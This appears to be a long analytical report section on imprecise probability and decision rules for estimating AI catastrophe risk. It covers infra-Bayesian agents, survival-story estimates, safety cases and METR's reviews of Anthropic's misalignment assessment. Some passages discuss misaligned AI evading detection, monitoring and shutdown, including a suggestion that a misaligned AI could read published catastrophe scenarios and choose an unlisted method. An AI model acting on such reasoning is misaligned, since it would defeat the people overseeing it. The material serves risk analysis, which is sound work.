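A very wide credal set may never narrow, however much evidence comes in, which philosophers call inertia. Updating by Bayes's theorem multiplies the odds of catastrophe by a number that depends on the evidence. If the set contains every probability strictly between 0 and 1, it contains all possible odds, and multiplying all of them by ten or by a thousandth gives all possible odds again. No test could change this set, even a test that nearly every catastrophic model would fail.

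A long record of observations has the same problem if the set contains priors that observations barely shift. Suppose a developer's priors for the chance that a release ends badly run from 0.01 to 0.99, and each has the weight of 100 earlier observations. After 1,000 safe releases, the upper probability is 99/1100, or 0.09. If some priors have the weight of a million observations, the upper probability is still 0.989. If the weight has no limit, it stays at 0.99 however many safe releases follow. To learn from the record, the developer therefore has to decide which priors to exclude.

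Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, argue that the trouble goes well beyond inertia. They simulated players who bet on a coin of unknown bias. Each game had five tosses. After seeing four, a player could bet on the fifth at a randomly chosen price or abstain, and players kept their observations between games. Each test ran for 1,000 games, with the coin's chance of heads set at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. One player, Stan, was an ordinary Bayesian with a flat prior, which treats every bias as equally likely. The others had sets of priors and used nine decision rules.

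Stan earned more than all the imprecise players when the coin was heavily biased. With other biases, some of them matched Stan, but none did better. Stan was also less likely to lose money overall, which counts against recommending imprecise beliefs as the cautious option. The imprecise players were slow to learn from small samples of tosses, even though these are quite informative. Radzvilas and colleagues call this an ambiguity dilemma because a wider set of probabilities represents ignorance better but leads to worse bets.

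A follow-up, *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* by Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), tested whether players using Dempster's rule would learn faster. These Dempster–Shafer players and the imprecise Bayesians both started with a range of 0.01 to 0.99 for heads. The study ran 1,000 tests for each bias, with seven decision rules. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, the imprecise Bayesians' range was 0.2 to 0.984 and the Dempster–Shafer players' was 0.206 to 0.976. The two groups' results were practically identical throughout. Under both approaches, the best rule was an optimistic one that put three quarters of the weight on an act's upper expectation, and the worst was maxmin. Maxmin players abstained in about 77 games out of 1,000 with Bayesian updating and about 76 with Dempster's rule, while Stan never abstained.

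The similarity is not very surprising, because the mass function that represented the tosses was built to have the same range as the imprecise Bayesian's updated beliefs. Dempster's rule then combined it with a starting mass function that was 98% ignorance, which barely changed it. The study shows that this extra step doesn't help, but turning the tosses into masses differently might have given different results.

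Stan's success also depends on the setting. Radzvilas and colleagues note that an ordinary Bayesian with a badly biased prior can lose to the imprecise players. They also say that Stan would do poorly if asked to bet on the share of heads in all 5,000 tosses, because Stan would expect it to be close to half. They are mistaken about this, since a flat prior makes every number of heads from 0 to 5,000 equally probable. A more serious limit for AI risk is that no bet in the game can lose more than 1 and there is always another game. Learning quickly from small samples is much less attractive when one of the possible outcomes would prevent any further games.

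### Ellsberg's urn in two stages

Ellsberg's urn, with its 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, shows how updating can lead someone to abandon a plan. Somebody draws a ball and first announces only whether it is yellow. If it is yellow, the chooser gets a fixed prize. Otherwise, the chooser bets on red or black for 100 dollars. When the fixed prize is 0, planning to bet on red amounts to bet A and planning to bet on black amounts to bet B. When it is 100 dollars, the same plans amount to C and D.

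A maxmin chooser who thinks there could be any number of black balls from 0 to 60, and whose utility is linear in money, plans to bet on black when yellow pays 100 dollars. That plan guarantees an expected 66.67 dollars, while planning to bet on red guarantees only 33.33.

The chooser now hears that the ball isn't yellow. Updating each distribution by Bayes's theorem gives red a probability between 1/3 (if there are 60 black balls) and 1 (if there are none), and black a probability between 0 and 2/3. The lower expectation is 33.33 for red and 0 for black, so the chooser switches to red. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency because the chooser abandons a plan that already took this possible announcement into account.

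A trader could profit from the switch. A chooser who starts with bet C would pay 10 dollars to exchange it for D. If the ball isn't yellow, they would pay another 10 dollars to exchange black for red, which leaves them with the same payoff as C, minus 20 dollars. If the ball is yellow, C and D pay the same, so they have lost 10 dollars.

A chooser who foresees the switch would rather not hear the announcement. Hearing it would lead them to choose C, which they value at 33.33 dollars, instead of D, which they value at 66.67 dollars. They would therefore pay up to 33.33 dollars to avoid free information.

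Changing the update rule only moves the problem from one case to the other. Under maximum likelihood or Dempster's conditioning, learning "not yellow" gives black a probability of 2/3, so the chooser bets on black, which fits the plan for D. But when yellow pays nothing, the same chooser planned to bet on red and now abandons that plan. Any rule that ignores the yellow prize once yellow is ruled out must recommend the same bet in both cases, whereas Ellsberg's choices require red when yellow pays nothing and black when it pays.

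Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made this a central criticism of the field in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). They argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists consider absurd, such as avoiding information or caring about sunk costs. They also doubt that sets of probabilities count as beliefs if there is no useful way to update them. On their account, people who make Ellsberg's choices are misapplying a habit of distrusting bets with hidden odds, which is sensible in ordinary life because the person offering the bet may have rigged it.

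### Rectangular sets, foresight and commitment

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed allowing only rectangular credal sets. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by taking the probabilities of the first-stage results from one member and the probabilities after each result from other members. With a rectangular set, a maxmin chooser who updates each distribution never has a reason to depart from the original plan.

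In the urn, however, making the set rectangular discards information. In one member of the set, 60 balls are yellow, so the probability of "not yellow" is 1/3. In another, 60 balls are black, so the probability of red given "not yellow" is 1/3. Combining these gives red a probability of 1/9, although the chooser knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. Other combinations raise it as high as 1. The lower expectation of D therefore falls from 66.67 to 0, and the chooser prefers C from the start. This makes the choices consistent, but it removes one of the two preferences that the theory was supposed to explain.

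The same thing happens with the safety test. Combining the lowest probability of a pass, 0.855, with the highest probability of catastrophe after each result gives

0.855 × 0.055 + 0.145 × 0.345 = 0.097

Scheduling a test would almost double the upper probability of catastrophe before anyone had run it. Rectangular sets make more sense when the uncertainty at each stage is separate, for example when a different mechanism with unknown odds operates each year.

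A second reply is to keep the original set and plan around one's later choices. The chooser works backwards from what they would do after each announcement and picks the best plan they would actually carry out. Marciano Siniscalchi developed this approach for ambiguity in 2011. It protects the chooser from the trader, because the chooser can see that paying for D would lead them back to C. But the chooser still pays to avoid the announcement. Defenders say it is reasonable to pay to avoid information that will change a later choice for the worse, much as people with a weakness for gambling avoid casinos.

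The third reply is that the chooser can commit to the original plan, either by leaving binding instructions or by resolving to stick to it. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff showed in 2007 how to update sets of probabilities so that the original plan remains best. Their rules have to take account of what the plan would have paid if the ball had been yellow, even after the chooser knows that it isn't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this attention to sunk costs absurd.

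In the safety test, commitment can also lead to an odd decision that few regulators would want to explain afterwards. When the upper edge for c is 0.03, the best plan under maxmin is to restrict whatever the result, which guarantees 0.08. Restricting after a pass and holding after a fail guarantees only −0.23, because if t = 1, a model that fails can't be catastrophic, and holding it back gives up benefits without preventing any harm. A committed developer therefore restricts even after a failed test, when the probability of catastrophe could be as high as 0.236.

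### Infra-Bayesianism

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for AI systems that builds the commitment into the update itself. They developed it because an ordinary Bayesian learner has good guarantees only if one of its hypotheses is true, and no machine can hold a complete hypothesis about a world that contains itself and others as complex. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can leave some matters open, and the agent assumes the worst about those.

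Each member of an infra-Bayesian set has two parts, a measure (a probability distribution μ multiplied by a scale factor λ) and an offset b. It gives a plan the value

λ × expected utility under μ + b

and the agent chooses the plan whose lowest value over the set is highest. At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0, so this is ordinary maxmin. When the agent learns something, it removes the possibilities that did not happen from each measure. It also adds to the offset whatever the plan would have earned in those possibilities, multiplied by their probability. A final rescaling leaves the order of the plans unchanged.

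Suppose yellow pays 100 dollars in the urn example, and let p be the probability of black. After the agent learns "not yellow", each measure assigns 1/3 to red and p to black, with an offset of 100 × (2/3 − p). A bet on red is worth 33.33 + 66.67 − 100p, which is lowest, at 33.33, when p = 2/3. A bet on black is worth 100p + 66.67 − 100p, or 66.67 for every p, so the agent bets on black, as planned. If yellow pays nothing, the offset is zero. The lowest values are then 33.33 for red and 0 for black, so the agent bets on red.

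| Rule | Bet if yellow pays 0 | Bet if yellow pays 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original maxmin plan | Red | Black |
| Each distribution by Bayes's theorem | Red | Red |
| Maximum likelihood or Dempster's conditioning | Black | Black |
| Infra-Bayesian update | Red | Black |

The offset works because the distributions with few black balls also have many yellow balls, so under them the plan was likely to pay on yellow. An agent that follows the rule never has to pay to avoid information. Infra-Bayesianism shows that an agent can follow such a policy mechanically, without willpower, but it doesn't answer Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection, because the agent's bet still depends on a prize it can no longer win.

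### Trying it on bandits

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) reported the first working tests in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They built an agent for bandit problems, which are simple repeated choices among arms that each give a reward with some probability. As a check, they gave the agent a single measure and the same hypotheses as a Bayesian agent, and the two made identical choices in four environments.

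In the next experiment, the chance of a reward was between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2, and it could change at every step in ways the agent could not learn. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best arm) is 0.3 per pull, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always pulls arm 1. The Bayesian baselines were each certain of one extreme case, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have pulled arm 2.

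They also tried Newcomb's problem, where one box contains 1 dollar and a predictor puts 10 dollars in another only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. The agent took only the predictor's box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below, which is the best policy. The agent had been told exactly how the predictor works, so this test involved no ambiguity.

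In the most relevant experiment, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm was a trap that could also give a reward of −1000. The regret figures imply 100 pulls per run and a 1% chance of the −1000 reward on each pull of that arm in a risky world, for an average regret of 9.6 per such pull. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was which, but none for whether the world was safe or risky. The Bayesian agents had probabilities for both. Some were greedy, always choosing the arm with the highest expected reward. Others used Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true.

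| True chance of a risky world | Agent (prior for a risky world) | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian (none) | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian (0.99) | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling (0.99) | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian (0.01) | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling (0.01) | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
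| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian (none) | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian (0.01) | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | Thompson sampling (0.01) | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When nearly every world was risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But its median regret was 39.6 out of a possible 40 when nearly every world was safe, because it learned which arm gave more reward and then avoided that arm almost every time.

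The advantage over the Bayesians depends on how wrong their prior was. Once an agent knows which arm gives the higher reward, that arm is worth 0.7 minus 10 times the probability of a risky world, and the other is worth 0.3. A Bayesian that put the probability of a risky world above 4% would therefore avoid the trap too, unless it thought the information from another pull was worth the danger. Aryal and colleagues tested only priors of 1% and 99%. They also did not include a maxmin agent that updates each distribution by Bayes's theorem. Without that comparison, the results are evidence about worst-case choice, but give little evidence about what the offset adds. The agent also handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so it has not yet been tested on the kind of staged decision the offset was designed for.

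### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Credal sets also appear in the theory of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler ones more weight. Some of these hypotheses are programs that eventually stop producing predictions, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. As a result, the probabilities of all possible continuations of a history may sum to less than the probability of the history itself. Mathematicians call a probability assignment that allows this shortfall a semimeasure.

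Researchers have often interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose interpreting it as ignorance instead. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation, and the resulting distributions form a credal set. The semimeasure is a convex capacity, so the Choquet integral of utility equals the lowest expected utility over that set. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the two interpretations give every policy the same value, because the worst continuation and death both give zero reward.

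Interpreting missing probability as death and interpreting it as ignorance give different values when the lowest possible reward isn't zero. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a dangerous action gives 2 half the time and otherwise ends the interaction. Each reward counts half as much as the one before, starting at one half, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always choosing the dangerous action is worth 2/3, and the agent chooses the safe one. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation, which still gives 1 at every step. The dangerous action is then worth 4/3, and the agent takes it. Assuming the worst is less cautious here than assuming death, because the worst case covers only the rewards that the model allows for.

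The ignorance reading has the technical advantage that, under suitable conditions, an algorithm can approximate the resulting values from below. This is not always possible on the death reading when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter say that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst about it, and they suggest that one might instead look for a principled way to redistribute it.

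## Turning evidence about AI into imprecise estimates

The release example assumes that c lies between 0.001 and 0.05. A real developer would have to derive such a range from evidence, even though no catastrophe has happened. Analysts have tried multiplying the chances that protections fail, assigning probabilities to written disaster scenarios, grading safety arguments, and combining partial beliefs with a record of safe releases. Each method leaves some number to judgement, and that number often determines the result.

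### Four protections in a chain

In 2025 the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne described four "survival stories", or ways in which humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (cultural plateau). If extremely powerful systems do arrive, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight). Destruction requires all four protections to fail, so its probability is

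P(technical plateau fails)
× P(cultural plateau fails, given that the first protection failed)
× P(alignment fails, given that the first two failed)
× P(oversight fails, given that the first three failed)

This formula holds for any four events, whether or not they are independent. Someone with no idea about any of the steps might put each factor at 0.5, which gives 6.25%.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the same ignorance supports a higher figure. Some oversight methods would use aligned AI, so they are unavailable if alignment fails. Grossi gives oversight a 0.5 chance of success and divides it equally between these methods and those that don't need aligned AI. If alignment fails, only 0.25 is left, so oversight fails with probability 0.75 and the total rises to 9.4%. A three-way split, which adds methods that depend on a research ban, leaves 0.17 and raises the total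 to 10.4%. Grossi describes the first increase as roughly a third, but it is a half, and the second is two thirds.

Grossi's assumptions also contradict each other. Grossi assumes that aligned AI guarantees oversight and that alignment has a 0.5 chance of success, so oversight by aligned AI must have at least a 0.5 chance too, not 0.25. Dropping the guarantee removes the contradiction, but the answer still depends on which question the analyst treats as unknown. An analyst who asks whether oversight would work after alignment has failed says 0.5 and gets 6.25%. One who asks about oversight in general, and then removes the methods that need aligned AI, gets 9.4%. The pignistic rule had the same weakness, since listing catastrophe as two states instead of one raised its probability.

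Using a range of values for each step avoids the arbitrary 0.5, but the relative uncertainty grows with each step. If each protection's chance of failure is between 0.3 and 0.7, the probability of destruction is between 0.8% and 24%. The largest value is 2.3 times the smallest for each step, and about 30 times the smallest after four steps. The result still depends on the number of steps. With eight steps, each between 0.3 and 0.7, the range would be 0.007% to 5.8%.

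To get the range in the release example from a four-step chain, a developer would need to put each chance of failure between about 0.18 and 0.47. Hardly anyone can tell 0.47 from 0.41 when judging whether a protection would fail, but lowering all four upper values to 0.41 would reduce the upper edge of c from 0.05 to 0.028. A developer who uses maxmin would then restrict instead of holding.

An expected utility maximiser needs only the mean probability of destruction, but that mean depends on how the errors in the steps are related. Suppose each of the four protections has a chance of failure that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. If the four chances are independent, the mean is 6.25%. If all four share one unknown value, it is 8.3%, because the cases where every protection is weak raise the mean more than the cases where every protection is strong lower it.

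Grossi also points out that attempting one protection can weaken another. Suppose a frightening accident leads to a research ban and funding dries up, but a powerful AI emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. Oversight would then rely on outdated methods. The formula allows for this in principle, since the chance that oversight fails is conditional on the ban having failed. In practice, the analyst has to distinguish a ban that nobody attempted from one that governments attempted but could not sustain.

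### Survival stories that nobody has listed

The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the four stories may leave out ways to survive. For example, there might be many superhuman AI systems, most of them misaligned, but none could take over because the others would stop it. People would not be detecting or disabling anything, so this hardly counts as oversight.

An obvious fix is to add a fifth protection, a catch-all for every other survival story, but Grossi argues that nobody can calibrate it. If the catch-all has a 0.5 chance of failing, the probability of destruction halves to 3.1%. If it contains four separate stories, each with a 0.5 chance of failing, the probability drops to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that the catch-all probably rules out giving a number or a range for destruction. Dung agrees that nobody can estimate the probability of a group of stories without some idea of what they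 are.

Grossi's conclusion about ranges is too strong. The catch-all's chance of failing is between 0 and 1 whatever it contains, so if the other four estimates are right, the probability of destruction is still at most 6.25%, though unknown stories could make it as low as 0.

In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound, and they are willing to add Dung's scenario as a fifth story. But they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. They grant that the list could be incomplete, but think it would be strange if the real reason were not on it. The analogy assumes what is in dispute. We know why people miss parties because we have seen it happen many times, but nobody has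 seen a society survive extremely powerful AI or fail to survive it.

Dung gets the lower bound by adding up the probabilities of specific ways in which AI could destroy humanity. If loss of control has a probability of 1%, and misuse has a probability of 0.5% in the cases where control holds, the total is about 1.5%. Missing scenarios can only raise this figure. Together with the upper bound from the survival stories, it gives a range of 1.5% to 6.25%. If the scenarios instead added up to 8%, the lower bound would exceed the upper one, and at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong.

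The two figures are bounds only if the analyst has estimated the listed stories correctly. Using 0.3 to 0.7 for each protection raises the upper figure from 6.25% to 24%. Guesses about loss of control and misuse are no more reliable than those about the protections.

### Writing disasters and pricing them

Dung's lower bound requires disaster scenarios with probabilities assigned to them. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) find in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that most existing work either builds scenarios or estimates risks, and seldom connects the two. Many published estimates measure only what a model can do, which is one input to a risk estimate.

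*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the work of estimating catastrophic AI risk between two groups. One group writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes. The other, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how often each kind of event would happen and how much damage it would do. A coordinating agency adds up the results, publishes them and commissions the next story.

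Their precedent is an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate what imaginary terrorist attacks would cost them. One scenario is a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and it specifies the street corner, the time and the wind speed. Nothing like it has happened, but insurers can work out which of their policies would have to pay out.

The model sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has yet imagined. Writing a story moves an event from the last group to the middle one. Events of each type k arrive at random at a constant average rate λ and cause an average loss ξ, so

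expected loss per year = sum over all observed and imagined types of λₖ × ξₖ

For example, an event that happens once in 200 years on average (λ = 1/200 per year) and costs 100 billion dollars (ξ) adds 0.5 billion dollars a year to the expected cost. Carpenter and colleagues compare the total expected cost with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't speculate and would notice only a fraction π of the imagined risk. That estimate is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ, which is 0.4 billion dollars a year if π is 0.2.

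That result assumes that the underwriters are right on average. If they overestimated the rate fourfold, they would report 2 billion a year, which is 1.5 billion too much, and the analyst who ignored the exercise would be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues consider the possibility of overanxious estimates, and their main safeguard is separating the two groups, since underwriters who did not write a story are freer to give it a probability close to zero.

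The terrorism exercise is weaker support for this than it looks, because insurers only have to estimate losses, not probabilities. They can use their policies to estimate what a bomb in Atlanta would cost, but not how likely the bomb is, and likelihood is the harder question for AI too.

The estimate also depends on how possibilities are divided. A bombing at a particular corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, so underwriters have to decide which wider class of attacks that scenario represents. If the classes for two scenarios overlap, adding their rates counts some attacks twice.

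Carpenter and colleagues' procedure gives a single figure, but underwriters could supply ranges instead. If they thought the event might happen between once in 1,000 years and once in 50 years, its expected cost would be between 0.1 and 2 billion dollars a year. The total would still leave out every catastrophe that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues list other limits too. For example, real disasters come in clusters and can trigger one another. They also suggest keeping some of the stories private, because a misaligned AI might read the published ones and choose a method that isn't in them.

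### Why confidence shrinks in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how confident a decision-maker should be in a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Its users first build a logically valid argument, then look for reasons to doubt it ("defeaters"), and finally judge whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

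The test case was a small part of an argument about cyberattacks. Its main claim is that the developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the AI offline within seven days. Three other claims support this one, and each depends on evidence and on an assumption that connects the evidence to the claim. The confidence values are invented.

| Supporting claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the assumption | Product |
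|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The AI goes offline within one more day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A seventh component, with a confidence of 0.8, is the assumption that these steps follow one another without delay. If all seven are independent, multiplying their confidences gives an overall confidence of 0.17. Assurance 2.0 also includes a more cautious method that adds up the doubts. The doubts total 1.5, which is more than 1, so the overall confidence is 0.

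Each of the seven components would need a confidence of about 99.3% for either method to give an overall confidence of 95%. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, and the complete safety case would have many more components.

The sum of doubts doesn't require independence, although they describe it as assuming it. The chance that at least one component fails can't exceed the sum of the individual chances of failure, however the failures are related. The chance that all seven hold can't exceed that of the weakest component, which is 0.6. An analyst who knows nothing about how the components depend on each other should therefore report a range of 0 to 0.6. Assuming independence gives 0.17, but that assumption is doubtful here because the same staff and budget might be responsible for all three steps.

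The range covers only the probability that the argument succeeds. For example, if monitoring took two days and the revision three, one supporting claim would be false, but the AI could still be offline within seven days. A failed argument for safety does not make a system unsafe, so the result is better read as a lower bound on the probability that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues' calculation instead treats the supporting claims as necessary as well as sufficient.

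Dividing one vague claim into five precise ones also lowers the total confidence calculated, even if it improves the argument, because each claim adds its own doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow analysts to adjust the figure upwards to compensate, but this adjustment is subjective. A better way to raise confidence is to add a second argument that relies on different evidence. If two arguments are independent and each has a confidence of 0.95, their combined confidence is 0.9975, but if both depend on the same hidden assumption, the second may add nothing.

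Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values and recommend using them for comparisons. For example, one defeater in the test case is that novel attacks have gone undetected for weeks, and another is that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. In Barrett and colleagues' figures, refuting the first would raise overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the second would raise it only to 0.20. The developer should therefore investigate the undetected attacks first, if that takes no more work.

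More elaborate methods can represent what this arithmetic leaves out. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events linked by conditional probabilities, allow for dependence between claims and differences in their importance. Dempster–Shafer methods can distinguish ignorance from disbelief. But a study by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, cited by Barrett and colleagues, found that proposed quantitative methods can give implausible results, and that their proponents usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them. In another study, researchers interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, and only one, who had used Bayesian networks, had a positive view.

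One obstacle is the number of inputs. Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, report that one Dempster–Shafer method needs four values for each basic claim or piece of evidence and at least three for each step of the argument. The seven components and four steps above would therefore need at least 40 numbers instead of seven. Diemert and Weber propose using words such as "high" and "low", each of which covers a range of values with blurred edges. People then don't have to choose between 0.93 and 0.94, but someone still has to write the rules for combining the words. Their built-in rule averages the inputs, so ten claims with "high" confidence give a conclusion with "high" confidence. If "high" means 0.7 and the conclusion needs all ten independent claims to be true, confidence in the conclusion should be about 0.03.

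Barrett and colleagues propose using language models as a panel of experts to supply the basic probabilities, so that others can reproduce the process. Reproducible answers can still share an error, as the narrow agreement among the 241 models in Kauk's survey showed. Barrett and colleagues also run into the catch-all problem. A developer who can't foresee new kinds of attack may rely on monitoring to catch them, but estimating the risk that monitoring will fail still requires some idea of what it might miss.

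More recent work on Assurance 2.0 examines whether decision-makers understand the argument. In Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), decision-makers write a statement showing that they can explain, challenge and revise the safety case, and list what they do not understand. They also have to identify simplifications that are strictly false and argue that each is "true enough" for the decision. The assumption that claims are independent would be an obvious example. The method produces no probability, but an honest list would be a reason to widen a probability range. The team applied the method to a fictional robotics company and to the argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, but has not yet tried its tests of understanding on real decision-makers.

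### A low best guess and an inadequate argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a real argument of this type about misaligned AI. It has eight main claims, most of which use verbal grades instead of numbers. One is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim, and Anthropic grades the conclusion from each as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

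The step from those grades to "very unlikely" depends on how much the four lines of evidence overlap. Suppose two lines are graded "unlikely", meaning a probability of 0.2, and two are graded "somewhat unlikely", meaning 0.35. If the lines are independent and the starting odds were even, Bayes's theorem gives a combined probability of about 0.02. If all four reflect the same underlying evidence, the probability stays at about 0.2 or higher, a tenfold difference that the verbal grades don't show.

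In October, three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

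These two judgements are compatible if the best guess is low and the range around it is wide. Jurkovic and colleagues gave no numbers, but suppose that in the release example a developer and a reviewer both have a best guess of 0.005 for c. The developer thinks c is at most 0.01, while the reviewer thinks it could be 0.05. Both would release under expected utility with the best guess, but under maxmin the developer would restrict and the reviewer would hold.

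Their reason for the low best guess also matters for later models. If the risk is low because capabilities are limited, the estimate applies only while they stay limited. A more capable model would need a new estimate even if every safeguard worked as before.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

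METR has also judged the size of a risk separately from the quality of the argument in other reviews. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

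### From partial confidence to an upper bound

A developer who can't argue convincingly that a system is safe may still be able to support a weaker claim, such as 90% confidence that the chance of catastrophe per release is at most 0.001. Conservative Bayesian inference turns this partial belief into an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. It considers every prior distribution that fits the belief and uses the one that gives the highest probability. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues published an early version of the method for safety-critical software in 2011.

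If the developer has no record of earlier releases, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability on a chance of exactly 0.001 and the other 10% on certain catastrophe. The upper bound is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

Now suppose that 37 comparable systems have been released without a catastrophe, as in the earlier example of a statistical cut-off. Certain catastrophe no longer fits the evidence. The worst prior now puts the 10% on a chance of about 0.028, which is high enough to be dangerous and low enough that 37 safe releases would not be surprising. Their probability is 0.999³⁷ = 0.964 if the chance is 0.001, and about 0.346 if it is 0.028. By Bayes's theorem, the expected chance of a catastrophe in the next release is

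(0.9 × 0.964 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.346 × 0.028) / (0.9 × 0.964 + 0.1 × 0.346) = 0.002

No other prior that fits the stated belief gives a higher figure. The table shows how the bound depends on the developer's initial confidence and which act maxmin selects when the bound is the upper edge of c.

| Confidence that the chance is at most 0.001 | Bound with no record | Act | Bound after 37 safe releases | Act |
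|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | Hold | 0.0084 | Restrict |
| 90% | 0.10 | Hold | 0.0020 | Release |
| 99% | 0.011 | Restrict | 0.0011 | Release |

After 37 safe releases, a maxmin developer would release if their initial confidence was above about 66%. Applying the earlier cut-off of 0.15 to the same record, without any initial confidence, gave an upper probability of 0.05, at which a maxmin developer would hold. The decision therefore depends heavily on the initial confidence, which someone has to justify, perhaps with a safety case.

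As long as the developer starts with some confidence, the method avoids the worst of the inertia of very wide credal sets. With 90% confidence, the bound falls quickly but never below 0.001, because that is the strongest bound the developer claimed.

For AI, the weak point in this calculation is the assumption that releases are comparable, meaning that each has the same unknown chance of catastrophe. This is reasonable for 37 runs of the same shutdown software in a power station. But if each new AI model is more capable than the one before, a record of safe releases of weaker models might provide little evidence about the next one.

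### Scoring forecasts that are ranges

People who rely on these estimates want to know whose estimates have been good. For single probabilities, a scoring rule penalises the forecaster once the outcome is known. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by reporting the probability they believe.

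In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no strictly proper scoring rule that gives a single real number exists for forecasts with lower and upper probabilities. For example, suppose a rule averages the Brier penalties for the two ends of the range. A forecaster whose range is 0.1 to 0.5 would then get a penalty 0.04 lower by reporting 0.3 instead, whether or not the event happens.

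| Forecast | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Range of 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Single probability of 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Reporting 0.3 gives a lower penalty than reporting the range, whether or not the event happens, so a forecaster whose actual estimate is the range would score better by hiding it. But if the penalties for the range are low enough that no single probability beats it in both cases, some forecaster with a precise probability can do at least as well by reporting the range instead.

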